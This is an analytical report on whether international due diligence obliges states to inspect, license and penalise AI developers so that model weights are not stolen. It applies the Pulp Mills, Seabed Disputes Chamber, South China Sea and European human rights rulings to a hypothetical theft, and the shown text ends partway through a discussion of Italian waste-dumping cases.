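# State supervision of AI developers' security: inspection, licensing and penalties under the duty of due diligence

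## What is a state asked to do about a private company's security?

In international law, due diligence is a state's duty to make reasonable efforts to prevent harm. (In business, the phrase means the checks a buyer makes before a purchase.) States owe this duty mainly to one another, and much of it concerns harm caused by private people and companies, such as a factory that pollutes a shared river. International courts have held that a government must watch over the companies concerned and act when they break the rules, as well as pass laws. Whether the duty also covers how companies that build the most capable AI systems guard them against theft is a newer question.

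In a hypothetical case, a country is home to a company that trains one of the world's strongest AI models. Parliament has passed a good statute that requires the company to keep the model's weights on a few guarded machines, limit who can reach them and report break-ins, with high fines for violations. But no ministry is responsible for checking compliance, no inspector ever visits, and an old copy of the weights sits forgotten on a poorly protected server. Someone steals it. Some months later, a criminal group abroad uses the model to break into hospital networks in a third country, whose government complains to the first. The first replies that it had a law, that the company broke it, and that a thief stole the weights. The legal question is whether the first country has met its duty of due diligence.

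### What the thief takes

Model weights are the numbers a trained AI model consists of, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. Developers produce the weights by training the model on vast amounts of data with expensive computers. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a finished model at less than half a cent for about 750 words. A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs computers and knowledge of the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, but may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

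A government has to act against model theft before it happens, because the developer cannot take a stolen copy back. The thief can duplicate the file at will, and the developer can monitor use and ban accounts only on its own service. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly: a Meta model in 2023 and, less clearly, a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

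The harm from a stolen model also extends beyond the company that lost it. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece, says China could use stolen American models to look for unknown software flaws, write malware that evades detection, and strengthen its military. The piece is concerned with the American lead over China, but a model that helps its holder break into American infrastructure will work on other countries' infrastructure too. The piece also mentions distillation, which transfers a large model's abilities to smaller and cheaper ones. Once a stolen model had been distilled, police could seize every stolen copy and the new models would still have its abilities.

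Weights are easier to protect in one respect, because they are specific files kept in specific places. The files of leading models run to terabytes, so an unusual transfer is easier to spot. A company can also gather its weights on a few secured servers, which an inspector can examine. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights with the know-how behind a model, which sits in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Know-how therefore cannot be gathered and inspected in the same way.

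The usual scale for how well a company guards its weights is RAND's, which runs from SL1 to SL5 and grades protection by the attacker it can probably stop. SL1 stops amateurs. SL2 stops professionals who are looking for an easy target, and SL3 stops organised cybercrime groups and insiders, such as a bribed employee. A system at SL4 can likely thwart the standard operations of the leading state hacking groups, the kind they can carry out more than 100 times a year. RAND's benchmark for SL4 includes four independent layers of security. SL5, with eight layers and storage on a completely isolated network, is for the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve for the time being and thought that some of the missing measures might take about five years. The experts it interviewed largely agreed about the two lowest levels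 but disagreed deeply about the two highest. Their views ranged from SL3 measures being enough to stop everybody to no system being able to seriously hinder a top state. RAND left it to others to decide which model needs which level, so a legislature or a supervisor (the public authority that checks developers' security and can order changes) would have to make that choice.

### Why the company's failure is not the state's

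The first country's reply, that the company broke the law, is a serious argument. The International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies and develops international law, set out the relevant rules in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which courts rely on heavily. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Conduct is attributable to a state when the law treats it as the state's own. This includes the conduct of ministries, courts, police and regulators, from central to local government, and of people who act on the government's instructions or under its direction or control. A company's conduct is not attributable to a state merely because the company has its seat there. The Commission explained in its commentary that responsibility should attach to what the state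 does as an organisation, and that the law should recognise that private persons act on their own account.

Under international law, the forgotten server is the company's failure. If that were the only rule, a government could leave dangerous work to private firms, ignore what they did, and owe its neighbours nothing. Due diligence closes this gap because it concerns the state's own conduct, and a wrongful act can be an omission. The International Law Commission gives the example of private individuals seizing an embassy. The host state is not responsible for the seizure itself, but it is responsible if it failed to take all necessary steps to protect the building or regain control of it. The same reasoning, applied to model weights, would make the home state (the state where a developer is based and which can regulate it directly) responsible for what its own authorities failed to do, such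 as a ministry hiring no inspectors or a regulator filing an incident report without reading it.

A government cannot excuse a breach of international law by arguing that its domestic law gave nobody the power to inspect. It also cannot argue that the job belonged to a province or an independent agency, since these are organs of the state too. If a foreign intelligence service carried out the theft, that service's government may have to answer for it, but the home state remains responsible for its own conduct under its own obligations.

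### Effort and outcome

The home state must try to prevent theft from the company. Lawyers call this an obligation of conduct, and a judge assesses it by what the state did. Under an obligation of result, the judge would assess the outcome, so a single theft would put the state in breach. Ridings (2025), in *Due Diligence in International Law*, sets a high standard of effort, requiring the state to use adequate means, make its best possible efforts and do its utmost. Penelope Ridings is the International Law Commission member who leads its study of due diligence as Special Rapporteur.

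The distinction suits the protection of weights well. If RAND was right that in 2024 nobody could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with standard tools, then no government could have met a duty to guarantee the safety of weights on such a system. Under an obligation of conduct, a home state that did what could reasonably be asked of it has breached nothing, even if an attacker of that class steals its developer's weights. Equally, five years without a known theft is weak evidence that a state was diligent, since the company may have been lucky or may not have noticed a theft.

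What due diligence requires of a state depends on the circumstances. The Institute of International Law's *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025), a resolution by a learned society of international lawyers, lists as factors the probability and degree of the risk, scientific knowledge, available technology, international rules and standards, and the state's own capabilities and resources. Where the harm may be serious or irreversible, due diligence also includes precautionary measures. The resolution covers the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere, and does not mention AI. If the factors are applied to AI anyway, most of them raise the standard for a rich home state, because a stolen copy of a model cannot be recovered and the state has the means to act. It is hard to tell how much higher the standard would be. Ridings notes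 that the International Court of Justice and the Law of the Sea Tribunal both called the standard for climate harm "stringent", but neither explained what a stringent standard requires beyond a lower one.

A standard this flexible can seem to bind nobody, and according to Ridings, some lawyers did come to see due diligence as soft law that left states to their own discretion. In *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal*, Oyarzábal (2026) argued to the International Law Commission, of which he is a member, that once the applicable rule establishes what diligence requires in a given setting, performing that conduct becomes the result a court looks for. If diligence requires a yearly inspection, for example, a court can check whether the inspection took place. The standard is therefore harder to evade the further it can be broken down into specific acts of this kind.

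### Rules, supervision and enforcement

The Institute of International Law's resolution also sets out what this effort involves. A state must adopt "appropriate rules and measures" and show adequate vigilance in enforcing them and in exercising administrative control over public and private operators. The wording follows the 2010 *Pulp Mills* judgment, on which the 2011 Seabed opinion also drew.

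In practice, the duty has three stages. The state first adopts rules. It then supervises compliance through permits, monitoring, inspections and orders, which together make up administrative control. When it finds a violation, it acts, for instance by ordering repairs, imposing a fine or withdrawing a permit. Vigilance is the continuing part of due diligence and covers everything the state does after the rules are in force. This report covers supervision and enforcement, and discusses the content of good security rules only where an inspector or a judge would need to know it.

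The government in the invented case finished the first stage and stopped. An essay from the Institute for Progress (IFP) gives two reasons to doubt that a company will be careful enough without an inspector, even with such a valuable secret to protect. A company bears only a fraction of the harm that a compromise of its systems could cause, so it will spend less on preventing one than the public would want. The leading developers are also in a race, and a company that invests heavily in security on its own falls behind competitors that do not. The essay argues for a large government security programme, so IFP has a reason to stress market failures, but the reasoning is ordinary economics and applies whether there is no statute or one that nobody enforces.

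Outsiders also have little information about how secure these companies are. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, with perhaps some SL4 work at the most advanced. The speaker called this a personal estimate because nobody states these things publicly. A government that does not inspect would also have to guess. Reading a company's written security policy would not settle the matter, since no such policy would have listed the forgotten server. RAND stressed that strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere, and that thieves can still take the weights from an otherwise well-defended company if a less secure copy exists.

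If the duty applies, having a law is therefore a poor defence. The home state could do better by disputing the conditions that a complaining state would have to meet. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, sets out three. The home state must have known of the risk or been able to anticipate it, it must have had power over the source, and there must have been a real possibility that reasonable action would prevent or reduce the harm. The first two are easy to show here, because the state had already legislated against such a theft and the company is on its territory. The argument would be about the third. An inspector with a list of machines would probably have found the forgotten server, but if a top intelligence service had taken the weights from the company's best-guarded machine,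 the home state could fairly say that no inspection would have stopped it.

A state could also cite a 2021 report by a UN group of governmental experts, which, as UNIDIR notes, does not impose a duty to monitor all digital activity in its territory. But inspecting a handful of known companies is a far smaller task than monitoring everything, so the report helps the state less than it seems to.

A state's most ambitious defence would be that the duty does not cover AI developers' security at all. The general law on due diligence is unfinished. The International Law Commission took it up as a separate topic only in 2025 and received Ridings's first report in 2026, and the United Nations' *Due diligence in international law*, an official guide to the project, still lists the outcome as work in progress. In July 2026 Oyarzábal told the Commission that nobody had yet clearly distinguished what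 due diligence requires of states from what it requires of private actors, and that he was not certain anyone could.

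## What did the Pulp Mills judgment and the Seabed opinion require?

The idea that a government must supervise companies as well as legislate for them owes much to two rulings, one about a paper-pulp mill and one about mining the deep seabed. The first is *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), a judgment of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which decides disputes between states. The second is *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion by the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). Both concerned what a state owed to others when private companies it had authorised or sponsored did risky work. Neither found that a state had supervised too little. Uruguay won that part of its case, and the Chamber was answering abstract questions. The rulings therefore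 give more guidance on what the duty contains than on how poor a state's performance must be to breach it.

### The mill at Fray Bentos

The River Uruguay forms the border between Argentina and Uruguay. Under a 1975 treaty, the Statute of the River Uruguay, the two countries manage it through a joint commission known by its Spanish acronym, CARU. In February 2005 Uruguay gave an initial environmental permit to Botnia, a Finnish-owned company that wanted to build a pulp mill on the Uruguayan bank, near the town of Fray Bentos. *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (Payne 2010) describes the mill as one of the largest of its kind in the world. Argentina objected and went to court in May 2006. The mill started up in November 2007.

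Argentina won on procedure. The treaty required Uruguay to inform CARU before issuing the permit, to send Argentina the environmental assessment through CARU, and to finish negotiating before it allowed construction. Uruguay met none of these requirements, and the ICJ found a breach by thirteen votes to one. Uruguay had argued that the companies had told CARU about the plans, but the Court replied that information from companies could not replace a report that the treaty required from the state. The Court held that declaring the breach was sufficient satisfaction for Argentina and refused to order Uruguay to dismantle the mill.

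The rest of the case was about pollution. Article 41 of the treaty obliged each country to protect the river and prevent its pollution by adopting appropriate rules and measures. These had to comply with applicable international agreements and, where relevant, take account of guidelines from international technical bodies. Neither country could relax its technical requirements or lower its penalties. Argentina read the article as an obligation of result, so that pollution alone would put Uruguay in breach, while Uruguay read it as an obligation of conduct.

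### "A certain level of vigilance"

The Court sided with Uruguay on this point, but it expected enforcement as part of the required conduct. In paragraph 187, which concerns a neighbouring article under which the two countries coordinate measures to protect the river's ecological balance, the Court held that a duty to adopt regulatory or administrative measures "and to enforce them is an obligation of conduct". It had just recalled, from an earlier dispute between Hungary and Slovakia, that prevention matters so much in environmental law because the damage is often irreversible and reparation has limits.

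Paragraph 197 of the Pulp Mills judgment deals with Article 41. Later texts, including the Institute of International Law's 2025 resolution, have reused the paragraph's wording. The duty covers "all activities which take place under the jurisdiction and control of each party", so it made no difference that the mill was private and foreign-owned. The state must adopt suitable rules and also show "a certain level of vigilance" in enforcing them. That phrase sets a minimum, but the Court did not say how high it is or give a unit for measuring vigilance, such as a number of visits or inspectors.

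The state must also exercise "administrative control applicable to public and private operators", so a government cannot excuse lax supervision by pointing to either private ownership or its own ownership. The Court's one example of such control is monitoring what operators do. Because "such as" introduces it, monitoring is strictly an illustration, and a state could try to show that it kept control by other means. That would be hard, since an authority that does not monitor will rarely know when to enforce. The stated purpose of these duties is "to safeguard the rights of the other party", so the neighbouring state can complain about lax supervision even if nobody in the supervising state does.

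The next sentence sets a stricter test for when a state is responsible. A state answers for a breach if someone shows that it failed to act diligently and thus to take "all appropriate measures to enforce its relevant regulations" against an operator. The two formulas are compatible if "all appropriate measures" means every measure that is appropriate in the circumstances, rather than every conceivable one. The regulations are the state's own, so a government that writes a demanding rule gives other states a definite standard to hold it to.

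### How the Court tested Uruguay

Argentina wanted Uruguay to prove that the mill was harmless, or at least to share the burden of proof. In paragraph 162, the ICJ applied its usual principle that whoever asserts a fact must establish it. The Court added that a precautionary approach might help in interpreting the treaty but did not reverse the burden of proof. The respondent should still cooperate by providing evidence in its possession. Argentina complained that Uruguay had much better access to the facts about the mill's waste water. The Court rejected this argument because Argentina had collected considerable data itself and had been able to see Uruguay's reports during the case or in public sources.

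To decide whether there had been harmful pollution, the Court used the treaty, CARU's water standards and Uruguay's domestic rules, including the conditions in the mill's permit. It then went through the measurements. There were plenty of them:

- DINAMA, Uruguay's environmental directorate, had monitored the river since March 2006, more than a year and a half before the mill opened. It sampled 16 sites independently of the company.
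- Botnia sampled four sites and tested its own waste water, and reported to DINAMA and to the International Finance Corporation, which had helped to finance the mill.
- Uruguay's water agency tested the river at the intake for the town's drinking water.
- An Argentine team from two national universities sampled ten sites.

The mill had exceeded its limits on a few occasions. The most notable reading, on 9 January 2008, was 13 milligrams of chlorinated organic compounds per litre of waste water, against a limit of 6. But the permit allowed the company to average its readings over a year, and the Court saw no convincing evidence of "a more enduring problem". One violation by the operator did not prove that the state lacked diligence, though a lasting pattern might have. The Court did not discuss what DINAMA did when it learned of the reading, which seems as relevant to the state's vigilance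 as the reading itself.

Phosphorus, which feeds algae, was a harder case because its level in the river already exceeded Uruguay's own water-quality limit. The mill discharged only about 15 tonnes in 2008, while the river received roughly 19,000 tonnes a year from all sources. The mill's waste water averaged 0.59 milligrams of phosphorus per litre, against a permitted 5. In 2005 DINAMA had advised that the mill's discharges were acceptable only if the company compensated for any increase in pollutants already at critical levels, and the permit made this a condition. In April 2008 Botnia and the water agency agreed on a scheme to treat the town's sewage. The Court took this compensation into account when it found no breach. This is the closest the judgment comes to a worked example of supervision, because the authority identified a risk and wrote a condition into the permit, and the condition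 led to action.

In paragraph 265 the Court concluded that there was "no conclusive evidence in the record" that Uruguay had lacked the required diligence or that the mill's discharges had done harm. Eleven judges voted for this finding of no breach and three voted against. The Court decided only that Argentina had not proved its case, and did not find that Uruguay's supervision was good. Most of the evidence was about water, and the Court judged the regulator largely by the state of the river. That is reasonable for a factory, because poor supervision is likely to show up in water samples, which a neighbouring state can take from its own bank. It would work badly for an AI developer, because poor security may leave nothing to measure until someone steals the weights, and a foreign government cannot test the company's servers from across the border.

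Two of the three judges who voted against the finding thought the Court had evaluated the scientific evidence in a flawed way. *Joint Dissenting Opinion of Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma* (2010) argues that the Court should have appointed its own experts or had the parties' experts cross-examined. The two judges said they were in no position to tell whether Uruguay had broken the treaty. The majority was also uneasy about how the expert evidence was presented. Several scientists had addressed the Court as members of the legal teams, and the majority wrote that it would have been more useful to hear them as expert witnesses, whom the other side could question.

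Although Uruguay won, under paragraph 266 it still has "the obligation to continue monitoring the operation of the plant" and must ensure that Botnia complies with Uruguayan rules and CARU's standards. The Court had similarly said that a state must have an environmental impact assessment carried out before a project begins, and that the project's effects must then be monitored continuously, where necessary for as long as it operates. The most recent data before the Court ran to mid-2009, and a later failure to monitor could have supported a new claim.

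### Responsibility to ensure

No state owns the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, which lawyers call the Area. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea treats it as the common heritage of mankind, and the International Seabed Authority administers it. A private company can mine there only if a state sponsors it, and that state must ensure that the company complies with the rules. In 2008 the Pacific island state of Nauru sponsored a company called Nauru Ocean Resources. Nauru came to fear that an accident could cost it more than the country possessed, and in 2010 it proposed asking the Chamber how far a sponsor's liability went. The Authority's council chose instead to ask three questions in more abstract terms, about a sponsor's obligations, its liability and the measures it must take. The Chamber's eleven judges answered all three unanimously.

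Under the Convention, sponsoring states have the "responsibility to ensure" that mining follows the rules. A treaty binds the states that join it and does not bind companies directly, so the Convention obliges each state to use its power over its own miners. In paragraph 110, ITLOS read "ensure" as an obligation of conduct and of due diligence rather than a guarantee, and set the high standard of effort that Ridings repeated in 2025. It found support in the French and Spanish texts of the Convention, whose verbs *veiller à* and *velar* are closer to "watch over".

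The Chamber explained this reading in paragraph 112. Holding a state liable for every violation by every person under its jurisdiction would be unreasonable, but it would also be unsatisfactory to rely only on the rule that private conduct is not the state's conduct. A duty to "ensure" lies between these positions. The Chamber quoted the vigilance passage from *Pulp Mills* to explain what such a duty involves.

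Measures that were once sufficient may become insufficient as science and technology advance, and riskier activities require a stricter standard of diligence. The Chamber thought, for instance, that exploring for minerals was generally riskier than prospecting, and extracting them riskier still. The general duties apply equally to rich and poor sponsoring states, since otherwise companies from rich countries could set up in poor ones to get lighter regulation. The Chamber called such hosts sponsoring states "of convenience". The main exception to this equal treatment is the duty to take precautions, which states apply "according to their capabilities".

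### Which measures, and how firmly

On the third question, the ITLOS chamber declined to give specific advice because, in its view, the Convention leaves the choice of measures to the sponsoring state and judges should not make policy. It then offered what it called general considerations, which differ a good deal in strength.

The Seabed opinion makes some measures mandatory. A sponsoring state must have laws and regulations and take administrative measures, because the Convention names both. Together they must be "reasonably appropriate" for securing compliance. Rules that protect the marine environment cannot be less strict than the Authority's own. Under paragraph 239, it is "inherent" in due diligence that the company's obligations are enforceable. Even a well-drafted mining law would fail this requirement if it gave no authority or court the power to compel the company.

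The Chamber also said that the measures should be in force for as long as the company holds a contract with the Authority. A state can sponsor a company before its legislation is ready, but until then the state does not meet its duty of due diligence and cannot claim exemption from liability. The state should keep the measures under review so that they meet current standards, and the measures should continue to cover the company's obligations after exploration has ended.

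The language on supervision is weaker. Laws and administrative measures "may include" enforcement mechanisms for "active supervision" of the company. Paragraph 234 lists provisions that a state may find necessary, depending on its legal system: checks on the company's finances and technical capacity, conditions for granting sponsorship, and penalties for non-compliance. The Chamber did not prescribe inspections or set a scale of fines. It noted the German and Czech seabed mining laws but did not treat them as a minimum standard.

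The opinion is not authority for a duty to inspect. A sponsoring state without inspectors could argue that its other administrative measures, such as compulsory reporting and a power to suspend work, were reasonably appropriate. This argument would be weaker for riskier activities, which require a higher standard of diligence.

The state's discretion is limited. Its measures must be "agreeable to reason and not arbitrary", and it must act in good faith and weigh the relevant options objectively, with regard to the benefit of mankind as a whole. Other parties can challenge an unreasonable choice before the Chamber. Whether a state meets this test therefore depends partly on how it reached its decision. A government that considered inspections and rejected them for good reasons is in a better position than one that never considered them.

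### Why a contract is not enough

In paragraphs 223 to 226 the Chamber held that a sponsoring state cannot fulfil its duty solely by signing an agreement in which the company promises good conduct. The Convention requires laws, regulations and administrative measures, and a contract is none of these. The Chamber also gave reasons that depend less on the Convention's wording. A contract binds only its parties, so only the company could invoke it against the state. It also lacks transparency, because the agreement may be secret or may not exist at all, and other states would find it difficult to verify that the sponsor had met its duty. Finally, a sponsor acts in the common interest of all states, and a private agreement with its own company does not show that it has done so.

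The Chamber objected only to using a contract in place of legislation. A state can sign a contract in addition to its legislation, and the contract may well contain useful detail. A government that relied on voluntary commitments from its AI developers would face the same objections about enforceability and outside verification.

### When the state has to pay

Under the Convention, a sponsoring state owes compensation only if the claimant shows that the state failed in its own responsibilities, that damage occurred, and that the failure caused the damage. ITLOS held that the causal link "cannot be presumed and must be proven", even though the sentence of the Convention that deals specifically with sponsoring states does not mention it.

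A state that has taken "all necessary and appropriate measures to secure effective compliance" is exempt from liability, even if its company broke the rules and caused great damage. Some participants in the proceedings had argued for strict liability (liability without fault), but the Chamber rejected this. The measures therefore serve both to make the company comply and to protect the state if the company breaks the rules anyway. The exemption does not cover the sponsoring state's direct obligations, such as applying a precautionary approach and assisting the Authority.

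The company's liability and the state's exist side by side. If the company pays for all the damage, the state owes no reparation. If the company goes bankrupt and the state was diligent, the victims may receive nothing. Some states wanted the sponsoring state to cover the shortfall, but the Chamber found no basis for this in the Convention and suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund. Victims of a bankrupt company may also receive nothing if the state was negligent but its negligence did not cause the damage.

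If this rule applied to the stolen weights in the earlier example, the country whose hospitals were attacked would have to prove that the home state's failure to inspect caused the damage. The forgotten server would help its case, but the home state could dispute causation by pointing to the thief's later sale of the model, the criminals' use of it and the hospitals' own defences.

Even if a claimant could not prove causation, the home state might still be responsible, because a breach can be wrongful without giving rise to compensation. The Chamber noted that the Convention's requirement of damage is an exception. Under customary law, the unwritten law that arises from the general practice of states, a state can be responsible for a breach that caused no material damage, unless the particular duty makes damage part of the breach. In 2010, the Court found that Uruguay had broken its duties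 to inform, notify and negotiate but found no resulting pollution, and Argentina received a declaration and no money.

### Treaty text and general law

Both rulings interpret treaties that already required the state to act. The ICJ had jurisdiction only over the 1975 Statute, and the court's passage on vigilance interprets Article 41 of that treaty. The Chamber held that a sponsoring state must adopt laws as well as administrative measures, that a diligent sponsor is exempt from liability, and that liability requires damage. All three rules come from the Convention, as does the Chamber's first reason against relying on a contract.

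The Court and the Chamber presented other statements as general law. In paragraph 101 the Court described prevention as a customary rule that grew out of the diligence required of a state in its own territory. It traced the rule to the 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment, under which a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. The Court also held that general international law requires an environmental impact assessment where a proposed industrial activity may do significant harm across a border, though each state decides what the assessment contains. The Chamber relied on customary law for the rules that private conduct is not normally attributable to the state and that a responsible state owes full reparation.

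The Chamber used the vigilance passage from Pulp Mills, a case about a South American river, to explain a duty concerning the seabed, along with the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. It evidently regarded monitoring and enforcement as part of due diligence, whichever treaty imposes the duty. The passage is good authority on what an existing duty of due diligence requires, but it does not create one. A state that complained about stolen model weights would first have to find a rule, in a treaty or in customary law, that covers the harm it suffered.

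## How do courts decide whether a state enforced its own rules?

*The South China Sea Arbitration* (2016) shows what a failure to supervise looks like, which neither *Pulp Mills* nor the Seabed opinion does. In this Permanent Court of Arbitration award, five arbitrators ruled on a dispute that the Philippines brought against China under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Much of the dispute was about maritime claims and artificial islands, but one part was about Chinese fishing crews who took endangered animals from coral reefs. China had laws against this, but the arbitrators found it in breach of the Convention because it did not enforce them.

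### Clams and dynamite

The animals included sea turtles and giant clams. Giant clams grow slowly, and collectors prize their shells. CITES, the treaty that restricts trade in endangered species, lists the turtles in its strictest category and the clams in its second strictest.

The arbitrators first examined what the boats had done. Reports from the Philippine navy, coastguard and fisheries authorities, some with photographs, described Chinese vessels repeatedly carrying corals, turtles or clams at Scarborough Shoal between 1998 and 2012. The authorities found four tons of coral in April 2000, and about 16 tons of coral and live clams in December 2005. The vessels flew the Chinese flag, so they were under China's jurisdiction.

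The arbitrators then asked whether China knew, because they held that a state aware of such poaching by its vessels must adopt rules against it and remain vigilant in enforcing them. The Philippines had raised the poaching with the Chinese embassy in January 2000, and in 2001 China assured the Philippines that it dealt with violators under its own laws. The Philippines complained again after the find of December 2005, and the arbitrators concluded that China was on notice "certainly by 2005".

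China joined CITES in 1981 and passed a wildlife law in 1989 that protects both sea turtles and giant clams. The arbitrators treated these rules as only one component of due diligence, and they found no evidence in the record that China had taken any step to enforce them against poachers. In April 2012, China had instead sent armed government ships to protect fishing boats with giant clams on board. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson publicly confirmed the mission and called the fishing legitimate, but the arbitrators concluded from photographs of the catch that China must have known what it was protecting.

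The arbitrators reached a different result on fishing with dynamite and cyanide, which also destroys reefs. They accepted that Chinese boats had used these methods. Philippine authorities had arrested 62 Chinese fishermen with explosives and cyanide in 1995, and had found explosives or cyanide equipment on Chinese boats several times between 1998 and 2006. The arbitrators also held that failing to take measures against the two methods would breach the Convention, but they declined to find that China had failed to take such measures.

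The arbitrators had little evidence that the Philippines had ever complained specifically about dynamite or cyanide. The one clear complaint dated from April 1995, before China passed its marine environment law of 1999. In 2000 a Chinese diplomat had asked the Ministry of Agriculture to act on dynamite fishing, and China had updated its fisheries law, which bans explosives and poisons. Local Chinese authorities had penalised fishermen caught blasting reefs early that year. The arbitrators also had little evidence of either practice in the ten years or so before the award, which suggested to them that China may have taken measures against them.

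The arbitrators learned of the penalty, and of China's assurance that it dealt with violators, from a Philippine embassy memorandum of February 2001. A known case supported the assurance on dynamite fishing, but none supported it on clam harvesting, where it mainly confirmed that China had heard the complaint. One penalty, reported second-hand by the other side's ambassador, is weak evidence of vigilance. It seems to have been enough only because the Philippines could show neither recent violations nor recent complaints.

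China took no part in the proceedings, so it submitted no patrol logs or list of fines. A government that appeared might have supplied such evidence. The finding on clams is therefore better authority on what happens to a state that shows no enforcement than on how much enforcement is enough.

### Knowledge without a complaint

Arbitrators can infer that a state knew about an activity from its officials' presence nearby, so the Philippines did not need a diplomatic note for every practice it complained of. In the years before the award, crews in the Spratly Islands began using boat propellers to break up reefs and reach the clam shells buried in them. One marine scientist estimated that China was responsible for almost 70 square kilometres of reef damage from this method. Satellite images showed the scars in areas that Chinese authorities controlled, at a time when those authorities were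 planning and building artificial islands there. The arbitrators inferred that China was "fully aware" of the practice and had tolerated it.

The arbitrators used the same reasoning to decide a separate claim about Chinese boats fishing in waters where only the Philippines had rights to the fish. The evidence was poor, consisting of Philippine military reports from May 2013 alone, by observers who mostly watched from a distance. The arbitrators accepted the reports because China claimed the waters and issued fishing permits for them, and because Chinese boats had behaved the same way at other reefs. Chinese government ships had closely escorted the boats in every reported instance, so their officers knew what the crews were doing and could have stopped them.

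The arbitrators acknowledged that most cases would be harder. Crews often fish illegally in secret, far from any official, and then it is "far from obvious" what the flag state (the state where a ship is registered) could realistically have done. A theft of model weights would usually resemble secret fishing more than escorted fishing, so a government could quote this passage in its defence. But the passage is about boats scattered across an ocean, so it would help less with a company whose address the government knows and whose servers an inspector could visit.

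### From rules to a working system

ITLOS (2015) had already described a flag state's duties in an advisory opinion on illegal fishing. *ITLOS Advisory Opinion* (Stephens, 2015) explains that a fisheries commission of seven West African countries asked for the opinion because illegal fishing was a serious problem in its members' waters, where most stocks were already fully exploited or worse. The commission wanted to know what flag states owed the countries whose fish their boats took. A flag state is in a similar position to an AI developer's home state because both have legal power over a private operator whose conduct can harm people elsewhere.

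In 2015 ITLOS was firmer on supervision than the Seabed Disputes Chamber had been in 2011. The Chamber had said only that a state's measures "may include" enforcement mechanisms, while ITLOS held that a flag state "has the obligation to include" mechanisms to monitor and secure compliance. Each state may choose the laws and measures that suit its legal system, but they must include monitoring. Penalties must be heavy enough to deter violations and to take away what the offender gained from them. The flag state must also ensure that its fishing vessels are properly marked, because an authority cannot enforce rules against a boat it cannot identify.

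When a coastal state reports illegal fishing, the flag state must investigate, take any action needed to remedy the situation, and tell the reporting state what it did. A court can check each step from the record without deciding how much vigilance is enough. The arbitrators in the South China Sea case repeated this duty in 2016. However, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea had derived it from an article of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea that requires a state to investigate reports of poor control over a ship, and no such article exists for AI companies.

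In answering the commission's question about liability, ITLOS considered whether a single violation could put a flag state in breach or whether it would take a pattern. The judges held that the frequency of violations was irrelevant, because the state answers for its own lack of diligence and not for what the boats do. A state could therefore be in breach after one violation, or have met its duty despite fifty. This is sound as a definition of breach, but frequency still matters as evidence. In *Pulp Mills* the lack of a lasting problem at the mill helped Uruguay, and in the South China Sea case repeated seizures over more than a decade made it hard to believe that China was unaware.

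In an advisory opinion on climate change and the oceans, ITLOS (2024) said that the duty requires a state to put in place a national system of legislation, administrative procedures and an enforcement mechanism, and to exercise "adequate vigilance to make such a system function efficiently". A state with an excellent statute could therefore fail the second requirement if its inspectorate carried out no inspections. The judges thought the duty especially relevant where private companies carry out most of the activity. They did not explain how a court would measure whether a system functions efficiently, and did not need to, because they had no dispute to decide.

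In its July 2025 climate opinion, the International Court of Justice repeated the vigilance passage from *Pulp Mills* and added that climate change calls for "a heightened degree of vigilance and prevention". It said that diligence also involves conduct such as assessing risks and, where appropriate, notifying and consulting other states. The Court applied the duty to the regulation, monitoring and control of private operators as well.

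The opinion matters for supervision mainly because it gave the vigilance passage a broader legal basis. In 2010 the Court had applied the passage to an article of a river treaty. In 2025 it placed the passage within the customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment, which binds states whether or not they have signed a relevant treaty. Some governments had argued that this duty covered only direct cross-border harm, such as smoke drifting into a neighboring country, but the Court disagreed and applied it to the global climate. The duty it described still concerns environmental harm, which is a different kind of damage from a break-in at a foreign hospital's computer network.

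### A rubbish tip and a poisoned province

Human rights courts have more experience with failed supervision, because the people who suffer from it can often bring a case themselves. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights considered a methane explosion in April 1993 at a municipal rubbish tip in Istanbul. The explosion brought waste down on the slum houses below and killed 39 people, nine of them close relatives of the man who brought the case. Two years earlier, experts had reported that nobody had taken measures to prevent a methane explosion at the tip.

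The court held that the right to life obliges a state to regulate dangerous activities, with rules that cover licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision and that compel those in charge to take practical precautions. Turkey had technical standards for rubbish tips, but the authorities had let this one open and operate without meeting them, and there was no coherent system of supervision to push those responsible to protect the public. The authorities knew or ought to have known of the risk to the people living nearby. A gas-extraction system would have been an effective remedy, and the court did not think it would have taken too large a share of public resources.

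The European court found a separate breach of the right to life in how Turkey responded after the explosion. The Turkish courts had convicted two mayors of neglecting their duties and given them suspended fines worth less than ten euros each, without addressing their responsibility for the deaths. A state can therefore fail at the last stage of enforcement even if it identifies the culprits and takes them to court.

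The city ran the tip itself, so the case was partly about a public body's own negligence. In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), private parties had illegally dumped, buried and burned waste, some of it hazardous, for decades in a part of Campania known as the *Terra dei Fuochi*, the land of fires. Organised crime was behind much of the dumping. About 2.9 million people live in the area. Parliamentary inquiries had reported on the problem since the 1990s.

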